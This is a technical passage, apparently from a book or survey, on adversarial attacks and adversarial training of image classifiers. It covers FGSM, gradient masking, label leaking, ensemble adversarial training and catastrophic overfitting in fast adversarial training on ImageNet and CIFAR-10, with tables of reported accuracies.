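With a large enough perturbation budget, several perpendicular directions can all lead to adversarial examples. For example, we can divide the pixels at random into four equal groups and make four copies of the signed gradient, each with the signs reversed in a different group. Any two copies agree on exactly half the pixels, so they are perpendicular. Each copy has the right sign on three quarters of the pixels and keeps, on average, half of the signed gradient's first-order effect. If the margin is linear and the budget is well over twice the step FGSM needs, all four are likely to succeed.

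In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this. They construct k perpendicular changes of L-infinity size ε that each have, on average, at least 1/√k of the signed gradient's first-order effect, and they show that this bound cannot be improved. For 50 directions, the bound guarantees 14 per cent of that effect, so under a linear margin the budget must be about seven times the step FGSM needs.

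They used the construction to search for adversarial directions from each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 brightness levels and a limit of 100 directions per image. On a standard Inception v3 network, they found more than 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions for 30 per cent of the images. They counted a direction only if the network misclassified the resulting image, so these results do not depend on the linear approximation being accurate.

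Adversarial directions are still rare among all directions. On a CIFAR-10 image, a random pattern of signs reaches a cosine of 0.1 with the signed gradient only about once in 66 million tries. The gradient lets an attacker find a large set of useful directions that random guessing would almost never find.

Which of these directions an attack finds depends on how it searches. On the same Inception v3 network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.13 between the changes made by a single-step attack and a multi-step attack. If both changes use the full budget on every coordinate, they have the same sign on 56 or 57 per cent of coordinates. The single-step attack still raised the network's error rate from 22 to about 70 per cent with a budget of 16 brightness levels.

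Any one of the 50 perpendicular directions would produce a successful attack, but at least one of them must be 82 degrees or more from the nearest adversarial example, wherever that is. A successful FGSM attack therefore shows only that the minimum distortion is no larger than the step, not that the signed gradient is the nearest direction. Success is much better evidence about direction when the budget is barely larger than the minimum distortion. If the boundary is flat and the budget is 1.1 times the minimum distortion, FGSM can succeed only if the components whose signs it gets right account for at least 95 per cent of the slope.

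## An ImageNet classifier trained against single-step attacks

A single signed step fools the standard Inception v3 network on most images. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns, can make this step fail while leaving most adversarial examples almost as close to the original images as before. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and Tramèr and colleagues later explained why it had seemed robust.

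### Robust to one step but not to several

Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each training batch with perturbed versions. They used a variant of FGSM that moves towards y_LL, the class the network considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 brightness levels, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. The iterated attack repeats the same kind of step, changing pixels by one brightness level at a time and keeping the total change within ε.

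| Attack | Budget (brightness levels) | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single step | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| Single step | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterated | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training made the network almost immune to the single step, but at a budget of 2 levels it protected only about 6 per cent of the images from the iterated attack. On at least roughly 45 per cent of all images, the network must have been right after a single step of 16 levels and wrong after an iterated attack of 2 levels. For most of these images, the distance to the nearest adversarial example was therefore at most an eighth of the length of the failed single step. FGSM was no more effective than the least-likely-class step. In a shorter training run, accuracy under FGSM at 16 levels was 72.2 per cent.

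Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness themselves. Training on iterated examples did not help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They still expected some protection against transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on one network and applies to another. Between two standard copies of Inception v3, about 57 per cent of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with about 14 per cent of successful iterated ones. The adversarially trained network therefore seemed vulnerable mainly to attacks that transferred badly.

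### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and tested it with the same attack. Its accuracy rose from 76.6 per cent on unchanged images to 87.0 per cent after a step of 16 levels, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so its pattern of signs depends on that label, and they suggest that the network learned to recognise the pattern. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack doesn't.

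The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with attacks that targeted the least-likely class. Accuracy was then 72.0 per cent under attack and 77.3 per cent without. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM computed from the true label. They also re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found that it had leaked labels too, but at most 79 out of 10,000. The attack caused far more errors than that, so nobody had noticed the leaks.

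Later experiments support the idea that a network can use the perturbation to predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues applied FGSM to MNIST with a step of 1.0, which replaces almost the whole image with the sign pattern, and one adversarially trained network still classified 43 per cent of the resulting images correctly. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations for randomly chosen labels. One of their CIFAR-10 networks predicted the random label for more than 90 per cent of images, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

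Avoiding the true label during training does not always prevent the effect. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network only on least-likely-class steps. Its accuracy rose from 92.3 per cent on unchanged images to 95.2 per cent under FGSM with a step of 16 levels. They propose a different cause. On a similar network, the gradient at the FGSM image was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the original image, so moving further in the original direction would lower the loss. But the correlation was negative only for steps of about one to three levels, so it probably does not explain the whole gain at 16.

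### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training should minimise the highest loss within the perturbation budget, averaged over the training images. Single-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM image instead, which takes far less computation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network can do this in at least two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no change within the budget causes a high loss:

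L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(x′, y) ≈ 0

Or its gradient can become such a poor guide that the single step misses the high losses nearby:

L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x′, y)

In both conditions, the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. Tramèr and colleagues call the non-robust result a degenerate minimum. This minimum is possible because the same weights determine the loss and the gradient the attack uses, so training can lower the loss at the FGSM image by weakening the attack.

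A small change to a classifier can reverse the direction of the FGSM step without moving the nearest adversarial example. For example, if a two-class classifier has one input, u, and margin 3 + 5u, FGSM with a budget of 1 moves from u = 0 to u = −1, where the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Changing the margin by at most 0.5, and only where u is between −0.1 and 0.1, can make its slope at zero −5. FGSM then moves to u = +1, where the margin is 8 and the loss is 0.0003. The nearest adversarial example is still 0.6 away in the opposite direction.

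Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the network had merely learned to tolerate one kind of perturbation. If it had, perturbations computed on it should still have worked against other networks. But single steps computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of only 31.1 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for steps computed on the standard Inception v3, so training had made the attack itself weaker.

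Kurakin and colleagues found that wider adversarially trained networks resisted single-step attacks better, and that networks of twice the normal width were almost as accurate under these attacks as without them. Gradient distortion could explain part of this result, because a larger network has more capacity both to become robust and to distort its gradient. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since robustness to iterated attacks also generally rose with width, with some exceptions.

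### Measuring the distortion

On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after a single least-likely-class step with the highest loss that an iterated attack found. The single step reached 19 per cent of that loss on the standard network and 7 per cent on the adversarially trained one. The true percentages could be lower, because the iterated attack may have missed the maximum loss.

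The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so only about 51 per cent of their signs agree if both use the full budget. The multi-step attack still fooled this network, but its direction was almost orthogonal to the signed gradient.

The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a nearly flat loss around each image does not explain why single steps were weak. If the slopes had stayed constant within the budget and the gradient had been spread over the pixels as before, the single step would have raised the loss 1.7 times as much as on the standard network. The slopes must therefore have changed very close to the images.

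Tramèr and colleagues' plots of the loss around individual images show the same thing. The loss rises sharply at the start of the signed-gradient direction but hardly changes farther along it. It rises more slowly at first in the signed-gradient direction of another network, but eventually becomes high enough that the image is misclassified. The classifier's own signed gradient points in the steepest direction at the image, but the loss stops rising steeply before the decision boundary.

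They also repeated their search for perpendicular adversarial directions that partly match the signed gradient. At budgets of 10 and 16 levels, they found none for about 80 per cent of the correctly classified images, although other attacks could still find adversarial examples for many of these. For most of the remaining images, they found 90 or more such directions.

The same thing happened on MNIST, though the size of the effect depended on the architecture. After adversarial training, the single step's share of the best known loss fell from 17 per cent to zero on one convolutional network and from 49 to 16 per cent on a fully connected one. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the fully connected network being very close to linear. Input dropout, which randomly removes pixels during training, also reduced the effect on another convolutional network, where the share fell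 from 25 to 8 per cent with dropout and from 23 to 1 per cent without it.

### Attacks that avoid the distorted gradient

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack first moves every pixel by α in a random direction, then spends the rest of the budget on one signed step:

z = x + α · s, where each entry of s is +1 or −1 at random

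x′ = z + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(z, y))

For ImageNet they used the least-likely-class version of this attack, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The table gives top-1 error rates, which count images that the networks misclassify even without an attack. The last column gives the error rate under the most successful of a set of transfer attacks from other networks.

| Network | No attack | Single step | Random step, then single step | Two gradient steps | Best transfer attack |
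|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 40.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |

If we assume that attacks never correct the model's mistakes, the single step fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 on about 6 per cent of the images the model had classified correctly. Taking the random step first raised this to 55 per cent, even though both attacks compute only one gradient.

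On a linear network the random step would make the attack worse, because its effects roughly cancel over many pixels and the remaining signed step is only half as long. The shorter signed step does not explain the improvement, since Kurakin and colleagues measured almost the same error with steps of 8 and 16 levels on their adversarially trained network. So the random step must help by giving the attack better gradient signs. In the one-input example, a random step of 0.5 in either direction leaves the altered region, and the gradient there points towards the adversarial examples again. The attack succeeds from −0.5 but not from +0.5, where the remaining step only brings it back to zero. With thousands of pixels, one wrong sign is much less likely to decide whether the attack succeeds.

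On the adversarially trained Inception v3, starting with a random step also worked better than starting with a gradient step, with an error rate of 64.8 per cent against 58.3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This conclusion does not hold for Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps did slightly better. The random step helped on the standard networks too, so gradients may be somewhat unreliable at the original images even without adversarial training.

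The transfer results contradict Kurakin and colleagues' expectation that their network would be protected. Single-step examples computed on Inception v4 gave it an error rate of 36.3 per cent, about 10 percentage points higher than examples computed on the network itself. Someone with full access to a network should be able to attack it at least as well as someone without, so this is good evidence of gradient masking. Random-step examples from Inception v4 transferred less well, with an error rate of 31.4 per cent, which suggests that they depend more on the details of the network used to compute them.

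### Ensemble adversarial training

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training perturbations on other, already trained networks. The network being trained therefore cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient. Each batch's perturbations come from either the current network or one of the fixed ones.

For Inception v3 with two fixed networks, this reduced the error under the best transfer attack from 40.8 to 34.0 per cent, but raised the error without an attack from 22.0 to 23.6 per cent. For Inception ResNet v2, the error under transfer attack fell from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent. The gradient also became more informative, with the single step's share of the best known loss rising from 7 to 13 per cent on Inception v3, and to 18 per cent with three fixed networks. Two gradient steps now did better than a random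 step followed by a gradient step.

An attacker with access to the network could still defeat it. Error rates under the random-step and iterated attacks were about the same as after ordinary single-step training. The protection against transferred attacks also weakened as those attacks improved, and in a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer one cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22 per cent. Their theoretical guarantee covered only future attacks not much stronger than those used in training.

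Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that the defence also failed against attackers who could query the network repeatedly. They argue that using other networks cannot solve the problem, because the degenerate minimum comes from training on perturbations of a fixed size. This explanation does not fit Inception v3 well, since Kurakin and colleagues drew a new perturbation size for every image and the gradient still became distorted.

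Training on multi-step attacks addresses the cause more directly, because a small distortion near the image is less likely to stop an attack that keeps recomputing the gradient, but it takes much more computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, also with Inception v3, on 53 machines. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought multi-step training had superseded their own method.

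Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argue that multi-step training can also reach a degenerate minimum. They attacked a PGD-trained MNIST network using gradients averaged over randomly displaced copies of the image, an idea close to the random step. Under an L2 budget of 4.0, the network's accuracy was 92.8 per cent against PGD and zero against their attack. But the network had been trained against L-infinity attacks, and under that norm its accuracies against the two attacks were similar, at 92.5 and 91.3 per cent. The gradient was therefore misleading under a norm not used in training, which is a different failure from the one in Inception v3. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10.

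Training on random-step examples takes less compute, but it did not work when Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST. The network correctly classified more than 90 per cent of random-step examples but only 18 per cent of PGD examples. They note that Wong and colleagues later made a similar method work by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early. Stopping early matters because a network trained on single-step examples can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks within a few passes through the data, which *SORA* (2026) and other recent work call catastrophic overfitting.

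## CIFAR-10 classifiers whose robustness collapses during training

Tramèr and colleagues examined their ImageNet network after training had already distorted its gradient. CIFAR-10 networks train quickly enough for researchers to test them repeatedly and see when the distortion appears. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, did this with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, the network lost all its robustness to PGD within a single epoch.

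| Measure on the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. If the gradients' entries behave like Gaussian draws, the two gradients differ in sign at about 10 per cent of the pixels when the cosine is 0.95, and at about 48 per cent when it is 0.05. After the collapse, a random change smaller than the budget was therefore enough to randomize the gradient's signs. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

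Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, and the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If both perturbations use the full budget at every pixel, these cosines mean that they agreed on 91 per cent of the signs at the first save and 50 per cent at the second. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73 to 80 per cent, so that figure alone would not have revealed the collapse.

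The directions diverge before robustness falls. In finer measurements of three runs, Pan found that the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. *SORA* describes a warning sign that takes less computation, the cosine between the gradient used to compute a training example and the gradient at that example. Single-step training already computes almost everything required for it. In one run, this cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

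A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. When Pan attacked a collapsed network with three steps of 2/255, its measured accuracy rose to 86 per cent, even though ten steps of PGD broke the network.

### A collapse caused by one filter

The cause of a collapse is hard to find in a network with 18 layers, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer and four filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image. This network also collapsed with a budget of 10/255. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies fine noise. This filter's weights, and those connecting it to the output, had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly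 its value before the collapse.

The filter changes the gradient by switching ReLUs. On an ordinary image, the filter's ReLU is off for most patches. Small random noise switches it on for nearly half of them. Only active patches contribute to the gradient, so the gradient at the noisy image comes mostly from patches that contributed nothing at the original image.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a formula for the cosine when there is only one filter. Suppose all patches have equal weight, 1 per cent are active at the original image and 50 per cent at the noisy one. Even if every patch that was active stays active, the cosine is

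0.01 / √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.14

An ordinary filter might be active on 50 per cent of patches at each point, and on 48 per cent at both, which gives a cosine of 0.96. In Bubeck and colleagues' random networks, hundreds of ReLUs could switch without much effect, but here one filter dominates the gradient, and its ReLUs switch together.

Gradient alignment is high before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a single-layer convolutional network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 for any perturbation budget, if it has enough filters and patches. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

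They could not identify a responsible filter in deep networks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found something similar in collapsed ResNet-18 networks, which had some weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs at a budget of 16/255. An ordinary penalty on the squared size of the weights did not, which suggests that the few extreme weights matter more than the overall size.

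### The wrong corner or the wrong distance

FGSM produces training examples only at the corners of the L-infinity box. Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start prevents collapse because it also produces examples inside the box. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on PGD perturbations that they moved to the corners. Accuracy under attack was 50.64 per cent, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD training and zero for FGSM training. Training on corner examples alone is therefore enough to make a network robust, provided the attack recomputes the gradient to choose the corners.

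Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, argue that the problem is the length of the step. They took images that the network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tried 100 step lengths, up to the full one, in the same direction. On a collapsed network, many of the shorter steps caused misclassification, so the prediction became wrong partway along the full step and was correct again by the end. They call this decision boundary distortion.

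In one 200-epoch run with random starts, this distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. Robustness returned between about epochs 45 and 72, while the distortion was absent, and disappeared for good when the distortion came back. Networks trained with two-step PGD showed no distortion. At the final collapse, the squared length of the gradient rose about 35-fold, making the gradient about six times as long. One would expect a steeper slope if the boundary had moved much closer to the images.

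*SORA* reports a network trained at 8/255 whose accuracy dropped sharply after an FGSM step of 2/255 but was high after a step of 6/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a milder version of this pattern, in which the average loss rose steadily with the FGSM step size on a PGD-trained network but not on an FGSM-trained one.

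FGSM would therefore look much stronger on a collapsed network if an evaluator searched for the smallest successful step for each image, as Marro and Lombardi did, instead of using only the training budget.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the perturbation's fixed size rather than its direction. The corner experiment is evidence against this, because its networks stayed robust even though every training perturbation had the full size. A fixed size seems to do harm when the direction comes from a single gradient at or near the image.

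*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) provides more direct evidence of changing directions. Each step of a Frank–Wolfe attack moves part of the way towards the corner of the allowed perturbation box given by the current signed gradient. The perturbation reaches its full length if the signs stay the same, but stays shorter if they keep changing, because the moves partly cancel. On an FGSM-trained network, these perturbations became shorter as the collapse began, around epoch 23. Two steps were enough to detect the change, even though they fooled the network on only 16 per cent of images.

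### Random starts and stronger noise

Wong and colleagues' version of FGSM starts from a random point in the box, takes a signed step of size α and clips the result back to the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that this makes the perturbation shorter. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At a budget of 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, the perturbation measures 7.1/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. They argue that the shorter perturbation helps because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

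If so, FGSM without randomness should work just as well once its step is shortened to match. With a step of 7/255 and training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.35 per cent. Random starts gave 45.60 per cent, and the full FGSM step gave 36.35 per cent. The shorter perturbation therefore seems to account for nearly all the benefit of random starts in this setting.

The benefit does not last as the budget grows. Without early stopping, FGSM training worked up to 6/255, or up to 9/255 with random starts, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Early stopping preserved some robustness at 16/255, where FGSM training with random starts reached 22.24 per cent and ten-step PGD training reached 30.65 per cent. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large enough budgets, so recomputing the gradient once does not always prevent collapse.

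de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a case that the explanation based on length does not cover. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full signed step from the noisy image and does not clip the result to the box. If the noise and the signs are independent, the root-mean-square change is

ε · √(4/3 + 1) = 1.53ε

or 12.2/255 at a budget of 8/255. This is much longer than an FGSM perturbation, yet N-FGSM avoided collapse at budgets where random starts failed. It matched or exceeded the robustness of GradAlign, a slower method described below, in about a third of the training time.

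The two results are compatible if shortening the step is only one way to keep the gradient useful. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around the image, and their plots show that the loss is much less distorted after N-FGSM training than after FGSM training. Noise also usually starts the attack outside any distortion very close to the image, as Tramèr and colleagues' random step did. Clipping reduced robustness in de Jorge and colleagues' tests. It cancels part of the signed step, so the training examples become more like random noise.

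### Slopes with unreliable signs

FGSM moves a pixel by the full budget even if the loss gradient at that pixel is almost zero. A tiny update to the network can change that gradient from 0.001 to −0.001, which moves the pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other in the next training example. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) propose in *ZeroGrad* that these reversals cause the collapse. Adversarial training tends to produce more gradient entries near zero, which could explain why the collapse comes late.

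They recorded the perturbations for the same batch of images in successive epochs. When robustness collapsed, the perturbations changed abruptly and the network's weights moved unusually far. When they ignored the 35 per cent of slopes closest to zero, the perturbations changed much more gradually and robustness did not collapse. This doesn't establish that steadier perturbations prevent the collapse, because stable training could have produced them instead.

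ZeroGrad leaves the 35 per cent of pixels with the smallest slopes at their random starting values and moves the others to the edge of the box. If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, the ignored pixels account for about 10 per cent of the total absolute slope, so the attack loses little of its first-order effect. A variant, MultiGrad, computes gradients at three random points and moves only the pixels whose signs agree at all three. This tests reliability more directly, since a small slope may still have a stable sign.

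The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts, step 10/255 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random starts, step 8/255 | not reported | 23.78% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.55% | 25.08% |
| MultiGrad | 47.85% | 25.31% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 24.52% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 26.79% |

ZeroGrad's perturbations are also shorter than FGSM's, so length could explain part of its success. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change is 7.0/255, almost the same as the 7.1/255 for random starts, but ZeroGrad is 2.5 percentage points better. Ignoring the small slopes thus seems to help even when it doesn't make the perturbation much shorter. On CIFAR-100, ZeroGrad ignored 45 per cent of the slopes, which reduced the change to 6.7/255. Random starts collapsed at 7.1/255 but worked at 6.5/255, so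 the shorter perturbation alone might have prevented the collapse.

### GradAlign and local linearity

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

η is a random point in the box, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so shrinking the gradient does not reduce it. Training has to differentiate the gradient itself, so it takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

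On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. It still worked after 200 epochs. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was little for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The ImageNet runs took too much compute to repeat, so this difference may have been chance.

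Zhao and colleagues got a very different result. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, all three of their GradAlign runs collapsed and ended with zero accuracy under PGD. Differences in the training schedule or in λ could explain this. The penalty may also have a weakness, because it compares gradients at random points, while an attack moves toward a particular corner. As in the example with the kink, the gradient can be steady at most random points and still change on the way to the nearest adversarial example.

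A network might not need high gradient alignment to be robust, even if GradAlign works. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably. Accuracy later dropped, then recovered between about epochs 20 and 60, although alignment was close to zero. Accuracy did not drop when they trained with GradAlign. They conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

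Sivashankar and Selvam's evidence that it is unnecessary depends on ten-step PGD finding adversarial examples in a network whose gradients change direction almost completely over short distances, which is where PGD is least reliable. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed networks had an accuracy of 11.4 per cent under ten-step PGD but only 0.08 per cent under AutoAttack. The recovery that Sivashankar and Selvam saw could therefore be partly gradient masking. They also used a small network and 1,000 test images, and the drops in robustness and alignment did not coincide, whereas in ResNet-18 they had.

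Other methods constrain the scores instead of the gradient. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the loss on a perturbed image with an upper bound that includes a quarter of the squared change in the scores. This penalizes large changes in the scores even when they favour the correct class, as they do on many FGSM images after a collapse. The bound works with any attack and adds little training time.

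### Why training does not undo the collapse

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that training can lower a network's single-step loss by weakening the attack. Pan measured how much this lowers the loss. An exponential moving average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the weights themselves, stayed 44 to 46 per cent accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The network lost 69 to 77 per cent of its robustness, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5 per cent and was no lower at the end.

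On this account, the weights drift towards the collapsed network because training hardly penalises this and nothing moves them back. But the loss may be less flat than it appears. Pan's training smooths the labels by 0.4, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of around 1.9, a change of 7.5 per cent covers about a sixth of the range between those two values.

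Images lost their robustness at different times. About 16 per cent of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and those with small margins tended to fail first. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), networks trained only on images with large gradients collapsed at smaller step sizes than networks trained only on images with small gradients. Both patterns suggest that images near the decision boundary, where the margin is small compared with its gradient, are more vulnerable.

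Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They suggest that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern for each class, which the network learns to recognise. The network of He and colleagues is evidence for this, because it predicted a random label from the perturbation computed for that label. Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between a perturbation and the average for its class. At 16/255, this raised the final accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 14.8 per cent.

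However, they also found that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after a collapse, and concluded that class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations. The signed gradient may therefore contain enough information to reveal the label even though most of it is neither a class pattern nor a useful attack direction. One epoch of training on unperturbed images can restore stable training, as it does for some networks with backdoors, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to recur.

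### Fast adversarial training in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained ResNet-18 with more than twenty methods under the same conditions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random starts | 48.3% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
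| Kim and colleagues' shorter steps | 51.5% | 38.3% | 2,121 s |
| ZeroGrad | 51.1% | 45.9% | 1,924 s |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, which hides most collapses. Without this selection, networks trained with plain FGSM would probably have robust accuracy close to zero.

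Kim and colleagues' method gives the most informative result in the table for the dispute about distance. It tries several step lengths along the FGSM direction and trains on the shortest one that fools the network. The network's accuracy is 13 percentage points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with about 4 to 5 for the other methods. Checking shorter distances seems to protect the network against PGD without removing many of the adversarial examples that PGD misses.

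*SORA* also adjusts the step length, but estimates it from curvature. It compares the loss's slope along the signed gradient at the start and end of the step. If the loss is quadratic and a step of 8/255 halves the slope, the loss will peak at 16/255. If the slope reverses but stays equally steep, the peak was at 4/255. The method uses a running average of the ratio between the two slopes to set the longest step for the next batch, then draws a random step for each pixel up to that length.

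On CIFAR-10, the method almost always chose the longest permitted step, so curvature rarely required a shorter one. The method made more difference on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for N-FGSM. Removing the rule for choosing the step length cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent, whereas removing the random variation between pixels hardly changed it. Distance can therefore matter a lot on some datasets, but it does not explain the corner experiment on CIFAR-10.

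Good results on CIFAR-10 often don't carry over to other datasets. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 was NuAT, which penalises differences between the scores for original and perturbed images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaged weights reached 26.9 per cent.

Pan combined a similar penalty with a safeguard that replaces the current weights with their moving average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. With the safeguard, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45 per cent, almost equal to that of PGD training with averaged weights, and training took about half as long. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack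 was 27.15 per cent, slightly higher than with PGD training, although the safeguard never triggered.

The reset has to happen before the averaged weights begin to lose their robustness too. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, which was too late, and final accuracy fell from 50.61 to 7.94 per cent. The safeguard also fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift along with the current ones. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. One run without the safeguard collapsed while its PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so the safeguard would not have triggered a reset.

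## Classifiers whose gradient points to the nearest boundary

Training made the gradient a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples in the collapsed CIFAR-10 networks, but it can also make the gradient a better guide. On some networks, a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one. On a few, the nearest adversarial example can be calculated from the gradient and the score with a formula.

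### Adversarial training lowers curvature

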